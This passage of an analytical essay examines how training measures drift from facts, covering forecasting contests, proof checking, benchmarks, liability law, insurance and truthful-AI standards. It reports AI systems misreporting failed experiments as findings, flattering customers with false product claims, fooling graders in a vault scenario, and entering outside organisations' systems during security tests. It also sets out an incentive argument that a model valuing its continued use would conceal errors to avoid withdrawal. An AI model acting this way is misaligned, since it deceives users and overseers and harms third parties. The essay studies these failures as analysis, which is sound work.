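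The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan or would report it truthfully, and a system can represent a fact correctly while saying something false. Richens and colleagues hope that developers could extract the agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans, without relying on its reports. To do this for the diamond in the vault, developers would first need to know that the agent is good at goals that mention the diamond, but people who see only the camera can't check whether it achieved those goals.

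### Does reality correct false beliefs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, known for warning that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, make a related argument that training corrects inaccurate beliefs. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. For example, an engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will build a bridge that falls down. Because there is only one world to be right about, feedback from many different problems pushes a system towards the same accurate beliefs and good methods of reasoning.

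On their account, goals get no such correction. A system with the wrong goal can still predict perfectly, so prediction errors won't correct the goal. Training penalises a wrong goal if it produces bad behaviour during training, but a wrong goal that produces the same behaviour as the right one earns the same score. Soares argued in the same year that a system's abilities would therefore carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour would. If they are right, people should worry more about systems that understand the world well but pursue the wrong goals than about systems that misunderstand it.

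The shopping assistant is consistent with this account. Customers' ratings changed what it said about the products but did not reward it for losing accurate information about them.

But in training, a score corrects the model, and that score doesn't always depend on whether the model is right about the world. The text-only model that beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays had never seen an X-ray. Its mistakes about patients' lungs didn't lower its score as long as it could predict the answer key. A language model in pretraining gets a better score for repeating a popular error than for avoiding it. The first model becomes accurate about the habits of the people who wrote the questions, and the second about what people tend to write.

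The contrast between beliefs and goals is also weaker during training than it first appears. The forecaster's rule about the west wind was wrong only beyond the mountains, so nothing in the wet valley could have corrected it. Likewise, training can't correct a goal that differs from the right one only outside training.

If a system keeps learning from results, it can correct a wrong rule more easily than a wrong goal. A forecaster who cares about being right will notice when predictions start to fail on the far side of the mountains, and will change the rule. Someone who is achieving a wrong goal has no such failure to notice. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that keep acting, see the consequences and suffer a loss when they are mistaken. It is weakest when the developer stops training before release and the model receives no information about later failures.

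Mythos 5 did receive feedback on its actions, but its mistake about the internet didn't stop it from pursuing the flag. Feedback from the world corrects a system's mistake only if the mistake interferes with one of the system's goals.

### Forecasting

Some measures depend directly on the facts. In a forecasting contest, entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The answers can't be in a model's training text, and an entrant can't change the outcomes by being persuasive.

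A good scoring rule also rewards honest forecasts. One common rule gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. If the chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Saying 95% averages −0.64 and saying 50% averages −0.69, and no other figure scores better on average than 80%. The forecaster who earned bigger tips for predicting dry weather had an incentive to understate the chance of rain.

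The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared them as a team with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead in each contest.

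| Contest | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would arise by chance 93.5% of the time. Results varied so much from question to question, though, that the contest could have missed a modest difference. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But in about a year the best bots had gone from a clear disadvantage to rough equality, on a measure that is hard to fake.

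A forecaster can still score well without studying the facts if somebody else has studied them. ForecastBench, another contest, gives entrants the market price on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them.

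The copier's forecasts depend on the facts only through the people who trade. A forecast stays the same if a fact changes and the traders don't notice, and it moves if they panic over nothing. This matters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 article about the institute's own contest. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI system anchored to market prices will move when the market moves, whereas superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) once rightly held steady when the US central bank had given no signal. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its point about anchoring doesn't depend on that. A fairer test of an AI system's own knowledge would hide the price or reward only improvements on it.

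Forecasting contests have to ask about events whose outcomes will soon be known. Success at predicting next quarter's car deliveries is weak evidence for the accuracy of a forecast for 2050, which nobody can score yet.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics offers an even stricter test. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. The program rejects a proof with even one invalid step, however confident its tone. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's new model took 30 hours to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2.

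The checker certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem and accidentally adds the condition that c is smaller than a. The new statement is trivially true, because cⁿ is then smaller than aⁿ and can't equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and a checker would accept a two-line proof of it. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is far less work than reading the whole proof, but a system that both wrote the statement and proved it could gain from a mistake in the statement or its definitions.

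A checker also can't test whether a proof is readable, whether the result is interesting or whether the model took the main idea from someone else without credit. For First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 mathematicians refereed AI solutions to ten research problems whose human solutions were still unpublished. They didn't know who had written what, and they gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Formal checking could replace much of the refereeing for correctness, but not for exposition or attribution.

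A valid proof does not show that the mathematics fits the world. A model could prove that a bridge will stand, given certain figures for the strength of the steel, and the proof would still be valid if those figures were wrong.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Most of what people want AI to do can't be checked against a future event or by a proof checker, so developers usually rely on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

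*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports scores from an earlier round, in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. This doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to replacing an employee. The easy requirements may account for most of those they met, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

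They give three reasons why benchmarks can mislead. Designers often choose questions that separate new models from old ones rather than models from people. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself. Some benchmarks also have defects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had recently reviewed eight benchmarks, verifying one and judging three to be flawed. The other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

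A single scale can also hide that two models with nearly the same total are good at different things. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

The results show that an AI system can lead the index and still not do the work that one employer expects of its staff. But falling short of Epoch's standard doesn't show that the system misrepresents the world. The tasks come from one organisation, the earlier round had only 11 of them, and some, such as designing a graphic, are partly matters of taste.

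One mistake from the earlier round was plainly about facts. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who checked only whether the report had a clear finding supported by data might have given it full marks.

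## Who bears the cost when the measure and the facts part

If Epoch AI had published GPT-6 Astra's failed runs as a finding, it would have misled its readers and later had to print a correction, but it would not have harmed Astra. The table below compares eight cases in the same way. Some of the harms are hypothetical, because nobody relied on the taxi model and the vault is imaginary.

| Case | Measure | Fact it stood for | How they parted | Who paid first | Who paid later | How the error got back into training |
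|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles and bottles | Offspring | Whether a female was there | People left bottles in the landscape | The male | Nobody known | He left fewer offspring |
| Taxi routes | Valid routes | The street layout | The tests had no detours | Drivers, if a company had used the model | The company | It didn't |
| Medical images | Correct benchmark answers | What the image showed | The wording gave away many answers | Patients, if a doctor relied on an answer | Doctors and hospitals | Researchers added blank and wrong images |
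| Confident guesses | Right answers, with no penalty for wrong ones | What the model knew | A guess never scored less than "I don't know" | Clients, opposing lawyers and courts | Lawyers who filed invented cases | Only if developers penalise errors |
| Shopping assistant | Ratings before the outcome | Whether the product was suitable | False claims pleased customers | Customers | The shop, through returns | Researchers collected ratings after a simulated outcome |
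| GPT-4o update | Users' approval | Whether replies served users well | Users often liked flattery | Users, and allegedly people around them | OpenAI | OpenAI withdrew the version and promised to change its training |
| Vault | Graders' verdicts | Whether the diamond was there | A perfect screen fooled the graders | The owner | The developer, if anyone found out | It couldn't while the screen worked |
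| Security tests | Finding the flag | Whether the systems were fair targets | A set-up error connected the test to the internet | Outside organisations | The developers | Anthropic searched its logs and repaired training tasks |

Only the beetle's mistake harmed the one who made it. It was also the only mistake that corrected itself without anyone noticing. In the other cases, someone had to discover the error and change the training.

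### How the kind of failure affects the cost

A measure that neither rewards nor penalizes accuracy is the easiest kind to repair. A forecaster who earns a flat eight coins an evening loses nothing by telling the truth, so a bonus that slightly outweighs the trouble of reading the barometer is enough. But the developer of a system may see no reason to add a similar reward, because a system that ignores the facts gets the same score as one that uses them. Whoever relies on the answers then bears the consequences of the errors.

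When a measure rewards falsehood, a bonus for accuracy must be large enough to outweigh that reward. When the listeners' tips made a false "dry" worth eight coins and the truth worth six, a one-coin bonus for accuracy would still have left the false answer worth more. More training also makes the problem worse, because the system gets better at finding the cases where a falsehood scores higher. Meanwhile, the developer sees the scores improve, as in the simulated shop, where ratings rose as customers' purchases got worse. The company may even earn money from the error, for example by selling a customer an unsuitable television.

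When the environment changes, the developer's test results can be accurate for the old environment and still not show how the system behaves in the new one. The first evidence of the problem comes from use, if anyone is looking for it, and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

### A fast learner inside a slow test

Animals learn both during their lives and through selection, and each process checks the other. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as optimisation at two levels. The inner level learns quickly from plentiful signals that may be misleading. The outer level is a slow, wasteful test, such as death or bankruptcy, that depends on what actually happened. If the inner learner goes wrong for long enough, the outer test removes it.

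Gwern's clearest example from AI is a 2018 DeepMind experiment with a team video game. Within each match, an agent learned from points for things like capturing flags. Agents learn quickly from points because they arrive often, but an agent could collect many of them and still lose the match. The researchers therefore trained a population of 30 agents and selected among them by who won, replacing weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The alterations included how much an agent valued each kind of point, so selection eventually corrected values that led agents to lose.

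The slow test isn't enough on its own because it provides so little information. A company makes millions of decisions and then either survives or goes bankrupt, which is a single yes-or-no result. Nobody can tell from a bankruptcy whether the accountant or the choice of city was to blame. Gwern cites a comparison on Atari games, where a computer can play thousands of rounds, and even there an evolutionary method needed three to ten times as much data as methods that adjust the network directly.

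For a deployed language model, the fast level is training on scores. The slow test is harder to identify. Customers can leave, the developer can withdraw the model, a court can order compensation, and eventually the developer can go bankrupt. Gwern calls the slow, outer test "uncheatable", which is roughly true of death but less true of bankruptcy, because bankruptcy depends only on costs that reach the company. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year from pleased customers while its product does $60 million of damage to bystanders. The developer will stay in business unless the bystanders can make it pay for the damage.

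Gwern quotes Thomas Carlyle on this problem. Carlyle thought that bankruptcy would eventually end every falsehood, but he complained that people first pass the burden down "from back to back, and from rank to rank" until it reaches the poorest, who can't pass it on.

Selection among companies is also weak because evolution needs copying as well as variation and selection, and companies can't copy themselves reliably. A successful firm's new division may have none of its strengths. Bankruptcy therefore removes some of the worst firms without making the rest much better, and it can take decades. Developers can copy a model exactly, so selection among models could work much faster. But developers usually select models with the same kind of measure they used in training. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was a second level of selection, and it failed because it relied on users' approval,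 as the new reward used in training did.

### Does it matter that the model has nothing to lose?

Some philosophers think a system with nothing at stake can't be mistaken in the full sense. John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes reckoning (the calculation that computers do very well) from judgement.

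Their argument starts from how people treat their own errors. A hiker whose map shows a bridge reaches the river and finds none. The hiker can't ignore this, because getting home depends on the actual river. Caring about the difference between the map and the river makes the hiker answerable to the river. A navigation program with the same false map doesn't care about that difference. Its users may call its output wrong, but they supply the standard. On this view, better training data would make the program's map more accurate without making the program answerable to anything.

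An engineer could reply that only the error signal matters. An autopilot doesn't fear crashing, but it tracks altitude closely because engineers tested it and corrected its faults. The forecasting bots on Metaculus have nothing to lose, yet the best of them roughly match professional forecasters because the contest scores them on what happened. The beetle risks his life and still tries to mate with bottles. Having something at stake is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking the facts closely.

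The reply is right about reliability, which the counterfactual test measures. It doesn't refute Haugeland and Smith, who are making a claim about what it takes for a system to hold itself to a standard. They also identify a practical difference, which is that the hiker gets an error signal during use whenever the map is wrong in a way that matters, while the program gets one only if someone collects it.

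A developer might therefore want to give a system something to lose. Gwern's discussion of pain suggests why this is difficult. Ordinary pain works because people can't turn it off. People with leprosy or diabetes can lose the ability to feel pain and then injure themselves badly. Researchers built gloves and socks that warned these patients of dangerous pressure or heat, but the patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

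An AI system with something at stake could have the same incentive to conceal errors, and might be better at acting on it. Suppose a system values staying in use at 100 points, and its developer would withdraw it if it admitted a serious error. If the developer finds one concealed error in ten, admitting the error is worth 0 and concealing it is worth 90 on average. Making withdrawal worse for the system widens the gap. One result from Anthropic's security tests is consistent with this. A model always gave up on a broken task once researchers told it that it could do so without penalty.

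### Is retraining a cost to the model?

Retraining and withdrawal look like punishments, but it isn't clear that they harm the model. Adjusting a model's settings after a low score is more like natural selection acting on a population of beetles than like one beetle feeling pain. Selection can make the habit of courting bottles rarer without the habit itself suffering.

A negative reward isn't necessarily a punishment either. Gwern cites an argument by Brian Tomasik about an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps and receives a reward of −1 or 0 at each one. If the programmer adds 10 to every reward, they become 9 and 10, but the best course of action stays the same, so the minus sign can't distinguish a punishment from a smaller reward. Tomasik suggests that whether the agent is avoiding or seeking something may distinguish them better, but even this is unclear, since an agent balancing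 a pole could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

Withdrawing a model can influence behaviour in two ways. The developer can use the failure to train the next model, which helps even if the current model cares about nothing. The current model can also foresee withdrawal and act to prevent it, which creates an incentive to conceal errors. Developers can correct a model's errors without settling whether it has interests that withdrawal could harm. At present, the companies' incentives matter most.

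### Why a developer may check too little

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone outside the decision. Suppose a developer expects a new system to do $24 million of harm. Each round of checking costs $1 million and halves the harm that remains. The last two columns show the developer's own costs, including checking, if it must pay for 5% or 25% of the harm. All figures are in millions of dollars.

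| Rounds of checking | Cost of checking | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Developer's cost at 5% | Developer's cost at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | **1.2** | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2.3 | **3.5** |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | **5.5** | 4.08 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 5.04 | 5.19 |

Four rounds of checking are best for everyone combined, including the developer. A developer that pays for only 5% of the harm does best with no checking, which leaves other people with $22.8 million of harm. It would choose two rounds if it paid for 25% of the harm, and four if it paid for all of it.

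A developer can end up compensating only 5% of the harm it causes, even if it doesn't evade claims and every court awards full damages. If half the people harmed realise what happened, half of those can prove it, and one in five of those sue, the developer compensates 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5% of the harm. For damages alone to restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm, courts would have to award 20 times the harm in each successful case. Rare audits of a model's claims weaken the incentive in the same way, because most errors go unpenalised.

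### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes such a claim easier to prove. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies first supply or put into use from that date.

Software now counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

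To help an injured person prove a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can't avoid liability to the injured person through a contract, or by showing that the product was safe when first sold if its own later update made the product defective.

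However, the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. It could help a patient whose treatment came too late because a model described a scan it never received. It wouldn't help a client who lost a case over invented citations, or a customer who paid for an 8K television and got a 4K one, because they lost only money. Companies whose databases a test agent entered couldn't claim either, because only natural persons can. These people and companies might have claims under other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

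Courts will also have to decide when a false or flattering statement makes software unsafe, which may be much harder than deciding whether a brake failed.

Developers have a defence if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This may protect a developer from a new kind of failure. It should be less useful when known tests, such as removing the image or changing one entry in a product table, would reveal the failure. The standard is what could have been discovered, not what the developer knew, so a developer gains nothing under this rule by choosing not to look for defects.

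The defence will vary by country. Finland plans to keep excluding it and Germany will retain it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith. Less than four months before the deadline, three of the 27 member states had put the directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. A directive generally doesn't give people rights against a private company until national law implements it, so some people may have to rely on older rules for a while.

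The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. This protects volunteers, but someone harmed by a freely shared model may have nobody to claim compensation from under the directive.

### Proposals in the United States

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits instead of new rules, but experts say existing US law may not cover agents that act on their own. If the courts find that a developer isn't responsible, lawsuits can't move the cost back to it.

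Several proposals would set liability by law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Supporters argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

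The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This description fits the security-test incidents well. The bill would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A civil penalty can give a developer a reason to check even when no victim sues, though it doesn't compensate anyone by itself.

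Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's biggest problem, since most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The draft also has only one Republican sponsor, and liability lacks broad support in that party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of the party. In 2025 the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis proposed partially shielding developers from liability if they disclose information about their models' training (VentureBeat, 2025). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care but override state AI laws.

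These proposals differ over what a victim should have to prove. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the developer took too little care. In the numerical example, a court would need to know that four rounds of checking were reasonable and that the developer did fewer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues that victims can't prove negligence because the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. It also objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the system. Its model bill for US states would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.

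The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. One reply, made in Lawfare, is that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable. That is true only if the developer receives enough of the benefits. Suppose the system in the example is worth $100 million to society but brings the developer only $4 million. With full liability, checking and compensation would cost the developer at least $5.5 million, so it wouldn't release the system, and society would lose a net benefit of $94.5 million. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that do a lot of good their makers can't charge for, such as tools for basic research.

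A commenter on the blog Hyperdimensional argues that contracts can handle some harms to third parties and that tort law, which lets injured people sue, should have a narrow role. The commenter suspects that harm to people with no contractual connection to the developer is relatively rare. Contracts suit the shop and the hospital, which can bargain with a developer over who pays for errors. But the companies that test agents broke into had no contract with the developers, and neither did the people whose data those companies held.

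Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds the company's assets. A developer with $10 billion in assets loses the same amount whether its system does $10 billion of damage or $100 billion. Bankruptcy is slow, and although it punishes the company, it also limits what victims can recover. The EU directive allows member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies from special schemes, preferably without public money, but this again shifts the cost away from the developer.

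### Insurance

Insurance can cover harms too large for the developer to pay for, and it can make the developer pay for risk before anyone gets hurt. If the developer in the example is liable for all the harm, an insurer that can see how much checking the developer does might charge $24 million with no checking and $1.5 million after four rounds. The developer would then choose four rounds, which cost $4 million. If the insurer can't see the checking and charges $6 million either way, four rounds would raise the developer's total from $6 million to $10 million, so it has no reason to check.

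The insurer therefore needs its own measure. If it sets premiums by benchmark scores, developers will have another reason to raise those scores, including in ways that don't reduce harm.

AI errors are also hard to pool. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. Claims average $10 million a year, and if the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $20 million. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and fail together, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and claims of $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a small insurer could survive only if the failures were independent.

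Existing insurance policies may not cover the new risks. Reed Smith advises companies to check theirs for exclusions and to see whether they cover software faults, lost data and psychological injury.

### Standards for truthful AI

All these remedies depend on actual or predicted damage. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging the statements themselves. Its standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The shopping assistant's claim that a 4K television was 8K would clearly qualify, since the correct entry was in its input. The customer wouldn't have to prove a loss or even notice the mistake.

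Industry or government could set up one kind of institution to certify systems and another to rule on challenged statements. Evans and colleagues think AI needs its own rules partly because the law often penalises lying only when someone intends to deceive, which is hard to establish for AI. Companies also lie less because their employees can be personally liable, and a model can't be. Evans and colleagues expect the standard to rise as systems improve.

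One reason to require truthfulness rather than honesty is to avoid what has been called strategic delusion. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for sales and punishes it only for saying things it doesn't believe. That penalty could make the assistant's beliefs less accurate, because training could favour an assistant that misreads the product table and sincerely reports that every television is 8K.

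Evans and colleagues worry that a government or another political interest could capture the body that decides what is true and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest body could hold back new ideas by treating its past rulings as settled. They suggest targeting only egregious falsehoods, letting AI systems propose unconventional theories, giving little weight to precedent and leaving human speech alone. These limits would reduce the danger, but only if the institutions they are meant to restrain respect them.

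The body's rulings would be another proxy. If the body made predictable mistakes, a model trained to satisfy it would learn to repeat them, like the reporter in the vault that imitates its graders. A standard for statements also doesn't cover actions, so a model could break into a database without saying anything false. The standard would miss much of the paltering that increased in the simulated shop, because each statement used to palter can be true.
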